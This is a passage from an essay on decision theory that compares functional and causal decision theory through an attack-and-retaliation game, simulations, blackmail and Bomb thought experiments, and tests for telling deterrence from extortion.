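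*'Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It'* argues that revenge evolved partly because it deters, even though people who take revenge are not thinking about deterrence. They expect to enjoy striking back, and the pleasure distorts how they weigh costs and benefits. Chimpanzees and bonobos retaliate too, which suggests the tendency goes back at least 5 to 7 million years, to their last common ancestor with humans. On this account, the threat of a nuclear second strike is credible because everyone recognizes the desire for revenge.

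A taste for revenge could have spread because it built useful reputations, rather than because it deterred one-off attacks. The article describes ancestral communities as rarely larger than 150 people. In a group that small, an attacker and his victim would meet again, and everyone else would hear what had happened. People may now feel this desire for revenge even when nobody is watching.

Kavka agrees that a vengeful defender escapes the paradox about rationality, though the moral problem remains. If she wants the attacker to suffer and doesn't care about anyone else she harms, retaliating serves her ends. He thinks this is why deterrence theorists seldom ask whether responding to an all-out nuclear attack would be rational. They worry more about responding to a limited attack, because the enemy might then strike again.

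Lewis judges the motive less harshly, because he thinks vengefulness is inseparable from love of one's country, at least for people like us, and he can't bring himself to condemn the two together. But he doesn't excuse nuclear revenge, because most of its victims would be people who obey the enemy out of fear and never chose to attack anyone.

A vengeful defender who follows CDT and a defender who follows FDT behave identically in the basic attack game. They behave differently when the attacker can't predict well or when the defender loses more by retaliating. The table gives their average losses, excluding the 12 that the vengeful defender gains in satisfaction. Every attacker in the table would not attack if he expected retaliation, and c is 10 except where stated.

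| The attacker | Vengeful defender's loss | FDT defender's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts each defender perfectly | 0 | 0 |
| Knows only that people from her country absorb attacks | 110 | 100 |
| Predicts with 99% accuracy, and c is 1,000 | 99 | 11 |
| Can recognize a bad temper but can't follow her reasoning | 0 | 100 |

The vengeful defender retaliates against an attacker who predicted her response from her nationality, although nothing about her could have deterred him. When retaliating would lose her 1,000, the 12 she would gain in satisfaction is not enough to make her do it, so she suffers attacks that a willingness to retaliate would have prevented. But she does much better against an attacker who can recognize only anger. That may be the most realistic of the four cases in dealings between people, because most attackers can tell when somebody is likely to lose her temper, while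 few could work out what a calm stranger's decision theory recommends.

### Topper's simulations

If FDT helps agents do well, one might expect it to spread in a population where successful agents have more offspring. Topper tested this with computer simulations. The agents play a game many times, and those that earn more are more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. In each generation, 1% of the population reproduces, 1% dies and 0.1% switches to a random type.

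His first game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents who cooperate get 7 each, and two who defect get 4 each. If only one defects, that agent gets 10 and the other gets 1. The population starts with equal numbers of FDT agents, unconditional cooperators, and defectors, who represent CDT. Each agent receives a signal of the other's type that is right 90% of the time. The FDT agents work out that they should cooperate only when the signal indicates another FDT agent. In the first generation they earn 6.8 on average, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators.

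The FDT agents came to dominate the population, even when defectors made up about 90% of it at the start. But they needed a signal that was right about 65% of the time. At 60%, cooperating was never worthwhile for FDT agents, so they defected like everyone else and had no advantage. When defectors greatly outnumbered them at the start, mutations also had to produce enough FDT agents for them to meet one another.

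The second game is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, payoffs of 1,000 and 10,000, and a predictor that is right 99% of the time. FDT agents leave the 1,000 behind when they see both boxes full, and they quickly came to dominate. Topper then ran the game six times with random payoffs and predictor accuracies, and FDT agents quickly dominated in three. If the predictor is too inaccurate for the payoffs, FDT agents take both boxes too, so neither type does better.

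In the third game, each agent guesses a number from 0 to 100 and tries to hit two thirds of the average guess. When the population starts with equal numbers of FDT agents, CDT agents and agents who guess at random, the FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly right, and the CDT agents guess 23.68. The population settles at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. This result is the least informative about the two theories, because Topper programmed the CDT agents to ignore one another when estimating the average. He concedes that this may be a shallow version of CDT.

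Nobody attacks or retaliates in any of these games. The transparent boxes come closest, because the agent gives something up after seeing what the predictor has done. But an agent who leaves 1,000 behind still gets 10,000, far more than she would have got from a predictor who expected her to take both boxes. She is like the farmer who returns his neighbour's help. A retaliator adds to a loss she has already suffered, and Gauthier changed his mind about that case.

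The simulations also can't show that the agents succeeded because they followed FDT, since selection favours agents for what they do, whatever their reasons. An agent who followed CDT but had bound herself to leave the 1,000, or who would have felt terrible about taking it, would have earned just as much in the second game. Topper himself suggests that trustworthiness may have evolved in humans because people can partly read one another's intentions, and Schwarz explains caring for others in much the same way. A test of whether FDT has any advantage in deterring attacks would have to compare FDT agents with vengeful CDT agents, using attackers who predict their responses and a cost of retaliating that changes from one attack to the next.

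## If the attack has come anyway, should the defender still retaliate?

Under FDT, the defender adopts a policy of retaliating because it prevents most attacks, but she has to retaliate only when the policy has failed to prevent one. Retaliating then loses her another 10 and gains her nothing. Critics of FDT think this is reason enough to reject the theory.

### Ruin or one dollar

Schwarz makes the objection with a blackmail case. You have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people's responses, though not infallible. You are certain you will never be in a similar position again, so refusing would not discourage anyone else. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. Under FDT you refuse, because blackmailers tend to leave alone the people who would refuse. He asks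 how that could be relevant now that you have been blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

The defender in the attack game is in the same position, because once the attack has come, she can no longer get the outcome worth 0. She may understand that retaliators do better on average, and wish she had bound herself in advance, but still see no reason to lose another 10.

Whether an agent who follows FDT refuses to pay the $1 depends on how often the blackmailer makes mistakes, as a commenter called James pointed out under Schwarz's post. Suppose that ruin is as bad as losing $100,000. If she would pay, she loses $1 every time, whereas if she would refuse, she loses $100,000 whenever he blackmails her by mistake. So she refuses only if he makes this mistake less than once in 100,000 cases. Schwarz replied that a possible blackmailer could still be reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing.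 That is correct and enough for his objection, but no ordinary blackmailer could predict people so well.

As in Mechanical Blackmail, she could refuse just often enough to make blackmailing her unprofitable. Schwarz could still object to the rare cases where she accepts ruin to save a dollar.

### Bomb

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) presents a version of the objection in a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box because she predicted the agent would take the right one, and left a note saying so. If she had predicted the agent would take the left box, she would have left it empty. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. The agent is the last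 person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

Under FDT, she takes the left box and dies. If she would do that on seeing a bomb, the predictor will almost certainly have left the box empty, and she saves $100. Judged in advance, this is the better policy unless she values her life at more than 10²⁶ dollars. People take much larger risks to save $100, for instance by driving to a cheaper shop, but this agent is choosing after she has seen the bomb.

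MacAskill argues that FDT violates Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that an agent who knows for certain what she will get from each option should choose the best one. FDT violates it in the attack game too, since it recommends retaliating even though the defender knows that she will get −110 by retaliating and −100 by absorbing the attack. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that it doesn't matter how rare such situations are, because the agent is in one.

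A reader of that essay asked why someone who follows FDT couldn't take the left box unless she sees a bomb in it. That policy wouldn't help her, because the predictor was forecasting what she would do on seeing a bomb. She would take the right box, so the predictor would put a bomb in the left one. Similarly, a defender who plans to retaliate but would drop the plan once attacked has a policy of not retaliating.

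Bomb resembles the attack game in that the agent's policy would almost certainly have prevented what she now sees, and following it now will only make things worse. But she can still escape the bomb by paying $100, while the defender can no longer avoid her loss of 100. In this respect Bomb is closer to blackmail. The stakes are also very different. The agent in Bomb gives up her life for a policy that would normally have saved her $100, while the defender gives up 10 for a policy that would normally have saved her 100.

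The predictor in Bomb also has no motive. Suppose instead that a criminal locks a company's files and demands $100 to release them, but only when he expects the company to pay, because a refusal would leave him with the expense of the break-in and the risk of arrest. Many people who would take the right box in Bomb might admire a company that never pays, so some of the horror of Bomb probably comes from its stakes and its pointlessness. A critic can reply that once the files are locked, the criminal's motives don't change what the company gains by refusing.

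In another case from Bentham's Bulldog, everyone in the world is asleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes you only if he predicts that, 30 years later, you will painfully cut off your leg for no benefit. Under FDT, you cut it off. Being someone who would do this has at least given you 30 years of waking life, whereas a defender who retaliates after an attack has gained nothing from her policy.

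### Could the attack have happened at all?

Some supporters of FDT reply that if the attacker predicts perfectly, a case in which the defender retaliates after an attack is contradictory. He doesn't attack a defender who would retaliate, so if he has attacked, she is not going to retaliate.

A commenter under Schwarz's post argues this way about blackmail, and quotes Soares as saying that the whole purpose of a decision procedure is to make it contradictory for the procedure to output a bad action. The title of *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) expresses the same idea. The post comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT. In it, a correspondent suggests that people go wrong in how they represent problems with very good predictors, not in their decision theories.

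The commenter is right that a contradictory story can't count against FDT, because we can't infer from it what the defender should do. Suppose a perfect predictor attacks a defender who retaliates. We can prove that she gets −110, because he attacked, but also that she gets 0, because he would have foreseen the retaliation and stayed away.

But Schwarz replied that he had fallible predictors in mind. An attacker who is right 99% of the time attacks one retaliator in 100, and a defender can be that one without contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this when they say that an agent should refuse to pay even if she knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her. In practice, a defender could never be sure that her attacker was a perfect predictor. If he attacked and she was confident that she would retaliate, she should conclude that he had made a mistake.

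### Which comparison counts?

The same commenter also argues that, when predictors are fallible, agents who follow FDT do worse only in rare situations. Suppose 100 retaliators and 100 absorbers each face one attacker who predicts correctly 99% of the time.

| | 100 retaliators | 100 absorbers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 1, who loses 110 | 99, who lose 100 each |
| Left alone | 99, who lose nothing | 1, who loses nothing |
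| Total loss | 110 | 9,900 |

Overall, the retaliators do far better, entirely because they are attacked less often. Among defenders who were attacked, the absorbers do better by 10, and among those left alone there is no difference.

Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He thinks a better test is which theory gives better results over a wide range of decision problems, however the agents came to face them. By that test, selfish CDT agents generally do better. He admits that he can't prove his test is the right one.

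Comparing defenders row by row is a form of dominance argument. Absorbing does at least as well as retaliating whether or not the attack comes, and sometimes better, so it seems that the defender should absorb. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that every decision theory has its own notion of dominance. The CDT version holds the attack fixed while varying the response. The FDT version instead holds fixed the link between the response and the attacker's prediction, and on that version retaliating dominates. Neither version is therefore independent evidence for the theory it comes from.

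A supporter might compare a defender who retaliates after an attack to a gambler who loses a good bet, since the loss doesn't show that the bet was bad. But the gambler has already staked her money when she learns the result, while the defender can still decide whether to lose another 10. The defender is like a gambler who can refuse to pay, so the analogy works only if such a gambler has some reason to pay. The two sides disagree about whether she does.

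James proposes treating thought experiments like the tests that programmers run on software. A decision theory passes a test if no other strategy would have scored higher than the one it recommends. James claims that FDT passes every such test and its rivals don't. Schwarz replies that one must first decide what counts as passing. In the attack game, retaliating passes if the scoring starts before the attack, but absorbing the attack passes if the scoring starts afterwards.

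Schwarz also describes a case, Procreation, where he sees no meaningful average on which FDT agents do better. A man is deciding whether to have a child, and he knows that having one would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So under FDT he has a child and is miserable, while a man who follows CDT stays childless and happy. A later commenter objected that the two men do not face the same problem, because the FDT agent's alternative to misery is never having been born.

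Suppose that, before a defender was born, an attacker spared her mother because he had worked out that anyone who follows FDT would retaliate. On Schwarz's reading of FDT, if somebody now attacks the defender in the same circumstances, she would have to count her mother's survival, and so her own existence, as a reason to retaliate. That reason goes well beyond the idea that a defender benefits from her own predictable character.

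### Is the attack game a fair problem?

Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT succeeds in fair problems, and some restriction like this is reasonable. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", under which an agent picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet. Its followers would do very well if a predictor rewarded them for following it, but that would be no reason to adopt it. The attack game counts as fair because the attacker cares only about whether the defender would retaliate, not how she decides.

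Yudkowsky and Soares have no exact definition of fairness, however, and they give an example of why it is hard to define. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on people's acts, yet the FDT agent always suffers it, while agents who follow other theories may escape. Yudkowsky and Soares think the FDT agent's result should be compared with that of a CDT agent who has to act differently from a copy of himself, but they have no general method for matching up problems like this. They say they have not been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses, which is weaker than a proof that none exists.

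A proof would not settle what the defender should do after an attack. Bentham's Bulldog points out that CDT agents get the most utility if one counts only what their acts cause, and EDT agents get the most if one counts what their acts are evidence for, so each theory does best by its own standard. The attack game is already fair and everyone agrees on the payoffs, so the two sides disagree only about whether to judge the defender's choice from before the attack or after it.

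### Might the defender be the attacker's model of her?

If the attacker predicts the defender by simulating her in detail, the simulated defender also sees an attack and has to decide what to do, so the real defender might not know which of the two she is. A reader quoted a reply to Schwarz by dxu, a user of the forum LessWrong, which argues that a blackmail victim may be real or hypothetical and that her decision determines which. If she pays, she is almost certainly real, and if she refuses, she is probably a hypothetical person in an unlikely world. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

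*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives a more careful version of the idea. Anthropics is the study of what to believe about which observer one is, and the ex ante optimal policy is the one that looks best in advance. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem thinks there is an even chance that she is the predictor's simulation. If she is, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real agent's box. If she is the real agent, taking one box loses her $1,000. The expected gain from taking one box is therefore 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so she should take one box even under CDT.

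The same reasoning works in the attack game. Suppose the attacker simulates the defender's response to an attack, and attacks only if the simulated defender absorbs it. A defender who expects to absorb would see one simulated attack and one real one, so she might think there is an even chance that this one is simulated. Retaliating saves the real defender 100 if the attack is simulated and loses her 10 if it is real, so on average it is better by 45. A defender who expects to retaliate can be certain that the attack is simulated, because no real one would follow. Her decision is evidence about whether she is a simulation, but it doesn't turn her into one, although dxu's wording suggests that it does.

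This reply still works if the attacker sometimes predicts wrongly. Suppose he simulates the defender 98% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin, so that his predictions are right 99% of the time. Over 100 opportunities to attack, a defender who retaliates will face 98 simulated attacks and, on average, one real one. When she sees an attack, she should therefore be about 99% confident that it is simulated, and retaliate.

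Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor in Newcomb's problem who simulates the agent half the time and tosses a coin otherwise, which makes him right 75% of the time. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent facing him should think the chance that she is simulated is a quarter or a third. Either probability is high enough for her to take one box. Cooper and colleagues prove that in a wide class of problems, suitable beliefs of this kind make the best advance policy acceptable under CDT, although they may make other policies acceptable too. Their methods require the predictor's behaviour to change continuously with the agent's policy, so they don't cover an attacker who always attacks if the chance of retaliation is just below 40% and never does if it is just above.

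Bentham's Bulldog objects that he knows he is conscious, and that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't. He adds that a self-interested simulation would not care what happened to the real person. Readers replied that they would care if they were the simulation. They also pointed out that if the real agent can tell she isn't the simulation, she can act differently from it, which would make the simulation a poor predictor of her behaviour. A defender who could tell the two apart would do best to retaliate only in the simulation.

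That is a good answer if the attacker simulates her. But most attackers would predict her response from a file and a rough sense of her character, without creating anything that deliberates about whether to retaliate. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify even with a prediction that isn't a simulation, because it behaves just as she does. This is much harder to believe than the idea that she might be a detailed copy. The answer also can't help a defender who is certain that the attack is real, as in the case Schwarz describes.

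### A theory of what to commit to

Some people sympathetic to FDT suggest treating it as a theory of commitment. On this view, everyone should make a general resolution, like the one Schwarz discusses, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. The resolution leads to nearly the same behaviour as FDT, but nobody has to call taking the box with the bomb rational. Bentham's Bulldog could accept much of this. He allows that something like FDT might describe the best dispositions to have, but thinks a decision theory should say which act is rational at the time of choice.

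This reading explains why a sensible person might end up retaliating, but it doesn't give her a reason to retaliate after an attack. Either her resolution binds her and she has nothing left to decide, or it doesn't and she can ask why she should lose 10 to keep it. She might feel she owes it to her earlier self to keep the resolution, but that would change her payoffs, just as a taste for revenge does.

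The timing of the resolution also matters. Cooper and colleagues note that a predictor in Newcomb's problem might rely only on the agent's DNA at birth. A CDT agent choosing a policy at any later time would still choose to take both boxes, because it would be too late to affect the prediction. Likewise, a defender who made her general resolution at 30 for causal reasons would exclude any attacker who had finished studying her when she was 20. Under FDT, she makes no such exception, provided that what the attacker learned then lets him work out how she decides now.

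In favour of FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an agent who follows it would not want to switch to CDT even after receiving the blackmail letter, because she expects that being the kind of agent who switches would make her a tempting target. A CDT agent would pay in advance to stop following CDT. Not wanting to switch is an advantage in a theory that someone has to live by. But it won't persuade a critic, because the FDT agent is content only as long as she judges her options from her position before the letter arrived.

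Schwarz concedes that neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares can prove their judgement from neutral premises. Once the defender has been attacked, absorbing the attack leaves her better off, and none of the four replies changes that. But she can't get the benefit of being a retaliator and then absorb the attack, because an attacker who predicts her well would expect her to absorb it. Any way of deciding that protects her from such attackers must sometimes make her retaliate when she gains nothing by it.

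### What does the attack reveal about the attacker?

An attack is also evidence about the attacker. Suppose that one potential attacker in ten is unresponsive and the others predict the defender's response with 99% accuracy. If 1,000 of them consider attacking a retaliator, all 100 unresponsive ones attack, and so do nine of the 900 responsive ones, because they mispredict her. A retaliator who is attacked can therefore be 92% confident that her attacker is unresponsive and that no policy of hers would have stopped him. For an absorber the figure is only 10%, because nearly all the responsive attackers attack her too.

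Under FDT, the defender still retaliates, because she calculates using the probabilities she had before the attack (her prior). The table shows her average losses for different shares of unresponsive attackers.

| Unresponsive share before the attack | Chance that someone who attacks a retaliator is unresponsive | Average loss if she would retaliate | Average loss if she would absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
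| 1% | 50% | 2.2 | 99.0 |
| 10% | 92% | 12.0 | 99.1 |
| 50% | 99% | 55.6 | 99.5 |
| 95% | 99.9% | 104.6 | 100.0 |

When half of all attackers are unresponsive, she retaliates even though she is 99% sure that this one would have attacked her whatever she did. She absorbs the attack only if unresponsive attackers were very common before it, as in the last row.

The defender should choose her policy using her prior estimate of the attacker, which doesn't depend on what she is about to do. If she instead used an estimate revised after the attack, she would keep changing her mind. In the second row, the attack raises her estimate from 10% to 92% if she plans to retaliate. This is just above the 91% limit at which retaliating stops being worthwhile, so she decides to absorb. But if she is going to absorb, the attack tells her almost nothing, so her estimate falls back to 10% and retaliating is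 better again. If she finally settled on absorbing, responsive attackers would foresee it and attack.

She can still take account of other evidence. For example, if the attacker has already attacked several people who were known to retaliate, he is probably unresponsive. Her policy could be to retaliate except against people with such a record. This saves her 10 each time one of them attacks, and it doesn't weaken deterrence as long as responsive attackers can't easily fake the record and would lose more by acquiring it than they would gain.

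A mistaken prior is more dangerous for this kind of defender than for one who follows CDT. Suppose she thinks a tenth of attackers are unresponsive, but the true share is 95%. She retaliates and loses 104.6 on average, when she would have lost 100.0 by absorbing. The mistake could be much larger if retaliating added 1,000 to her losses. With a prior of 5% unresponsive, she would still retaliate, and if the true share was a half, she would lose about 556 on average, compared with about 100 for an absorber. After an attack, even her 5% prior implies an 84% chance that the attacker is unresponsive, but she doesn't change her policy in response.

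The defender can learn from a series of attacks if her prior left open how common unresponsive attackers are. Suppose she meets a different attacker each time, and starts with a 90% credence that only a tenth of attackers are unresponsive and a 10% credence that all of them are. Five attackers in a row would attack a retaliator about once in 65,000 times if only a tenth are unresponsive, but every time if all of them are. Judged from her prior, the best policy is therefore to retaliate at first and stop if the attacks keep coming. This policy would be risky against a single attacker who could strike repeatedly, since he might put up with a few rounds of retaliation to make her stop.

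If she started out certain that only a tenth of attackers were unresponsive, no number of attacks would change her policy. A defender who followed CDT could be just as wrong about her attackers, but she would absorb every attack whatever she believed about them.

A surprise attack also raises a practical problem, because the defender may never have thought about how many attackers are unresponsive. She then has to work out after the attack what she would have believed before it. By then she knows that deterrence has failed, and she will find it hard not to conclude that she should have expected it to fail.

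## How does deterrence differ from a threat that should be ignored?

FDT's supporters advise people not to give in to threats, because nobody gains by threatening a person who predictably refuses. But a defender who is disposed to retaliate is also making a threat, and it protects her only if the attacker gives in to it. By the same reasoning, the attacker should apparently ignore her threat.

### Blackmail and deterrence in one game

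The economist Daniel Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968) describes both blackmail and deterrence as coercion, the use of threats to influence someone else's choices. His subject was extortion and coercion in general, not only threats to reveal damaging information (InvestSMART, *The art of blackmail*, 2013).

In Ellsberg's game, the target of a threat can comply or resist, and the threatener can accept the target's choice or punish it. A threat is a policy of harming someone who doesn't comply. Carrying it out usually leaves the threatener worse off too, so the threat is hard to believe. Ellsberg says the threatener can make it more plausible in four ways. He can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses if he doesn't follow through, leave the target unsure what would be rational, or seem irrational. All four would help an extortionist as much as a defender,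 and so would a reputation for following FDT.

In the attack game, the defender is the threatener and the attacker is the target. The attacker complies by refraining and resists by attacking. For comparison, suppose that a poor man demands money from a rich woman. The sum is worth 20 to her and 100 to him. If she refuses, he can damage her property, which would lose her 50 and him 10.

| What happens | Deterrence: attacker, defender | Extortion: rich woman, poor man |
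|---|---|---|
| Target complies, threatener accepts | 0, 0 | −20, 100 |
| Target resists, threatener accepts | 20, −100 | 0, 0 |
| Target resists, threatener punishes | −30, −110 | −50, −10 |
| Target complies, threatener punishes anyway | −50, −10 | −70, 90 |

The target's payoffs are all 20 lower under extortion than under deterrence, and the threatener's are all 100 higher. Adding the same amount to all of a player's payoffs doesn't change which option is best, so the two games are strategically identical. The attacker could describe the attack game as extortion, in which the defender demands that he give up a gain of 20 and threatens to make him 50 worse off if he refuses.

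FDT doesn't rule out extortion either. If the rich woman can predict the poor man perfectly and pays whenever she expects him to punish a refusal, he gets 100 by being someone who would punish her and nothing otherwise. His reasoning is the same as the defender's when she decides to retaliate.

### Doing as well as a rock

Yudkowsky argues for refusing threats on the grounds that a rational agent should do at least as well for itself as a rock, since behaving like a rock is easy. He makes an exception for cases where somebody will spend resources to punish particular ways of deciding. An agent can do better than a rock by responding to offers of trade that benefit both sides, but he thinks it gains nothing from being able to respond to threats. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes this argument and disputes it.

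His example is the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player can cooperate, defect or press a third button, Nuke, which gives both players −100. The players can read each other's source code, or they have track records of doing what they say. One player could threaten to press Nuke unless the other cooperates, while planning to defect himself. That player would have no reason to threaten a rock, because a rock can't respond.

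With the payoffs from Topper's Prisoner's Dilemma, a rock that always defects gets 4, because its opponent does best to defect too. A player who gives in to the nuclear threat gets 1, which is less than the rock gets, while the threatener gets 10. A player who can recognize and accept an offer to cooperate gets 7, which is more than a rock can get.

In the post, the author objects that a threatener might have a good reason to nuke rocks. If people could escape him by turning themselves into rocks, his other victims would do the same, so he nukes the occasional rock to convince the others to surrender. This turns the game into Chicken, and the threatener is now a rock that never swerves. The author asks whether Yudkowsky's agent would refuse and get both players nuked, or do the sensible thing and cooperate.

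This is a good objection to the comparison with a rock. Against such a threatener, a rock gets −100 and a player who surrenders gets 1, so an agent that wants to do at least as well as a rock may surrender. Yudkowsky's exception doesn't clearly apply, because the threatener punishes everyone who doesn't cooperate, regardless of how they make decisions.

But suppose that the players who surrender would otherwise have cooperated with him. He gains only 3 from each of them (10 instead of 7) and loses 104 on each rock he nukes (−100 instead of 4). To come out ahead, he needs at least 35 surrenders for every rock, so if more than about 3% of the people he meets are rocks, he would do better to trade with the rest. Yudkowsky's advice therefore works much better if other people follow it too.

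The attacker can make the same comparison. If he heeds the defender's threat, he gets 0. He would get 20 if he were as unresponsive as a rock and the defender, seeing this, absorbed his attack because retaliating would be useless. Advising him to heed her threat while advising her to ignore an extortionist's requires some difference between the two threats.

### Four tests

People have proposed several ways to distinguish threats that one should ignore from legitimate deterrents. The table applies four of them to the defender's retaliation, the poor man's demand for money, and a responder's refusal to let a proposer keep eight of 12 chips. A useful test would classify only the poor man's demand as a threat to ignore.

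| A policy is a threat to ignore if | Retaliating for an attack | Demanding money | Refusing an unfair split |
|---|---|---|---|
| it leaves the target worse off than no interaction, even if the target complies | No | Yes | No |
| it exists only because the target would respond to it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| it compels an act instead of preventing one | No | Yes | Unclear |
| the threatener is the first to depart from a fair division | No | Yes | No |

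### What would have happened otherwise

The default is what would have happened if nobody had made a threat. *Extortion and trade negotiations* uses it to give exact conditions for extortion:

- The threatener likes it best when the target surrenders.
- Surrendering leaves the target worse off than the default.
- Carrying out the threat leaves the threatener worse off than either the default or backing down.
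- If he carries it out, the target is also worse off than under the default.

If the default is that the two sides never interact, the demand for money meets all four conditions. The rich woman would have had 0, but the demand leaves her with −20 or −50. Retaliation fails the second condition, because an attacker who refrains gets 0, the same as if the two sides had never interacted. Refusing the split leaves both players with nothing, as walking away from any other deal would.

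Deterrence meets all four conditions for extortion under a different default that the attacker could propose, in which he attacks and the defender absorbs it. Compared with that default, he is 20 worse off if he refrains and 50 worse off if she retaliates. Retaliating would also be worse for the defender than absorbing, and his restraint is her best outcome.

His proposal is not far-fetched. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that the default might be what people would do if they were only maximizing their own utility. In the attack game, that default is that he attacks and she absorbs it. The essay describes a similar problem with laws that punish people for not helping in an emergency. If a pure egoist wouldn't help, such laws are technically extortion, although most people consider them legitimate.

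Real disputes are often about what the default is. *Extortion and trade negotiations* gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis. For the Americans, the default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles. For the Soviets, it was that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the Americans were doing in Turkey. Similarly, when a company wants to cut pay, the union may treat existing pay as the default, while the managers insist that the default is for the company to make a profit.

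*Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* asks why the default should matter, since someone responding to blackmail already knows that the default didn't happen. But without a default, it is hard to distinguish doing good, such as giving to charity, from merely refraining from harm, such as not blowing up somebody's car.

The post hypothesizes that "blackmail" is what it feels like when the mind has already concluded that it shouldn't cooperate. If so, "don't respond to blackmail" is not very useful advice, because the main difficulty is deciding what counts as blackmail. The identical games of deterrence and extortion support this, since no one could tell from the payoffs which label to use.

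Readers of the post tried to save the default by defining it as what people expect or what they ought to do. One reader said that someone who demands $1,000 to pull a drowning child from a pond seems to be blackmailing the bystander, even though the demander would otherwise do nothing. A moral default gives the right answer in that case, but it doesn't help with a firefighters' strike, where the city and the union may each accuse the other of endangering people.

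### Policies that exist only to get a response

Another test is why the threatener would do the harmful thing. In the discussion under *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, the author says that people aren't making a threat if they act in their own interests and not to influence anyone. A landlord who evicts a tenant for not paying wants to let the flat to someone else, so the tenant should pay. Likewise, a driver should swerve to avoid a boulder rolling down a hill. But the author says that an agent who follows FDT or a similar theory would not swerve if somebody set the boulder rolling because he expected drivers to swerve.

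Schelling notes in *The Art of Commitment* that the United States hardly needed to tell the Russians it would fight if they attacked it, but went to great lengths to convince them it would fight for its allies. An attacker who already expects resistance is responding to a fact about the defender, so the defender doesn't need to threaten him.

The test is clear, but under it the defender's retaliation counts as a threat to ignore. Retaliating is not locally worthwhile, so she adopts the policy only because attackers respond to it. The responder's refusal is a threat for the same reason, since she gives up four chips she could have had. If retaliating recovered more than it lost the defender, it would pass the test, but CDT would recommend it anyway.

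A reader of *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* proposed a similar test, which defines the default as what a player would do if he thought his target couldn't respond to incentives. In the attack game, this test oddly counts retaliation as blackmail but not the attack itself. The defender would absorb the attack if she thought the attacker couldn't respond to incentives, but the attacker would still attack a defender who absorbed every attack regardless, because he would gain 20. The test identifies attempts to influence people, which are not always worse than harming them.

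*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* seems both to doubt deterrence and to endorse it. It says that criminal punishment that exists only to prevent crime would not work on smarter people, but that it is important to respond very transparently to a nuclear strike with a nuclear strike. These views are compatible if today's governments are not as smart as those people. But then deterrence would work only on attackers who hadn't learned to ignore threats.

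A commenter objected that if people want less crime, a smarter population should be able to make punishment work at least as well as it does now. The author replied that a society of smart people would overthrow an unfair government before giving in to its threats. That may be true, but this reply makes the answer depend on whether the threat is fair, not on why the threatener made it.

Whether a demand is a threat also depends on how the person making it came to have his motives. Someone who enjoys blowing up cars would do it anyway, so if he demands money to stop, he might claim to be selling a favour. The author answers that his demand is still a threat if somebody shaped his desires in order to influence people. It isn't clear how far back to look for such influence. For example, a vengeful defender would retaliate for the pleasure of it, but humans may enjoy revenge partly because it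 deterred attacks on their ancestors.

*Extortion and trade negotiations* describes a case where nobody plans the threat. Photographers sometimes catch adulterous couples by accident and charge them to suppress the pictures. If only those who work near popular meeting places can make a living, the rest will change jobs. The remaining photographers are there because couples pay, even if none of them chose to work there for that reason.

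One way to counter a threat is to make another. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's $10,000 and costs her $500. She demands $1,000 not to press it. Bob has a button that would destroy $2,000 of her money and cost him $1,000. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500.

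Suppose Alice threatens many people like Bob and always carries out her threat when they refuse. She profits as long as fewer than two thirds of them refuse. If they all have counterthreats like Bob's, she profits only if fewer than 29% refuse. Bob's button is a deterrent, but like Alice's, it is useful only because the other person responds to it. The essay warns that others may not be able to tell whether someone is preparing such a counterthreat or preparing to threaten people.

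### Preventing an act and compelling one

Theorists of coercion distinguish deterrence, which prevents an act, from compellence, which brings one about. The defender wants the attacker to do nothing, while the poor man wants the rich woman to hand over money, so the defender seems to be deterring and the poor man compelling. The responder's case is less clear, because the threat could be preventing a greedy offer or compelling a generous one.

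*Credible commitments* uses North Korea to show that both threats and promises can either compel or deter. Other countries could threaten to cut off aid or bomb power plants, or offer to invest in the country, to compel it to give up a nuclear program or deter it from pursuing one. The same threat of bombing might therefore be deterrence before the program starts and compellence afterward.

Whether a threat is meant to prevent an action or compel one may affect how hard it is to make the threat work, but it doesn't show whether the target should ignore it. A gangster who threatens to burn down any new shop on his street is trying to prevent something, while a court that orders a thief to return a stolen car or go to prison is compelling him to act. Most people would condemn the gangster and support the court.

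### Fair shares

Asking who first departed from a fair division gives the expected answer in all three cases. The attacker has no claim to the 20 he would gain, the poor man has no claim to the rich woman's money, and the proposer has no claim to eight of the 12 chips. The defender and the responder are only reacting to someone who asked for too much.

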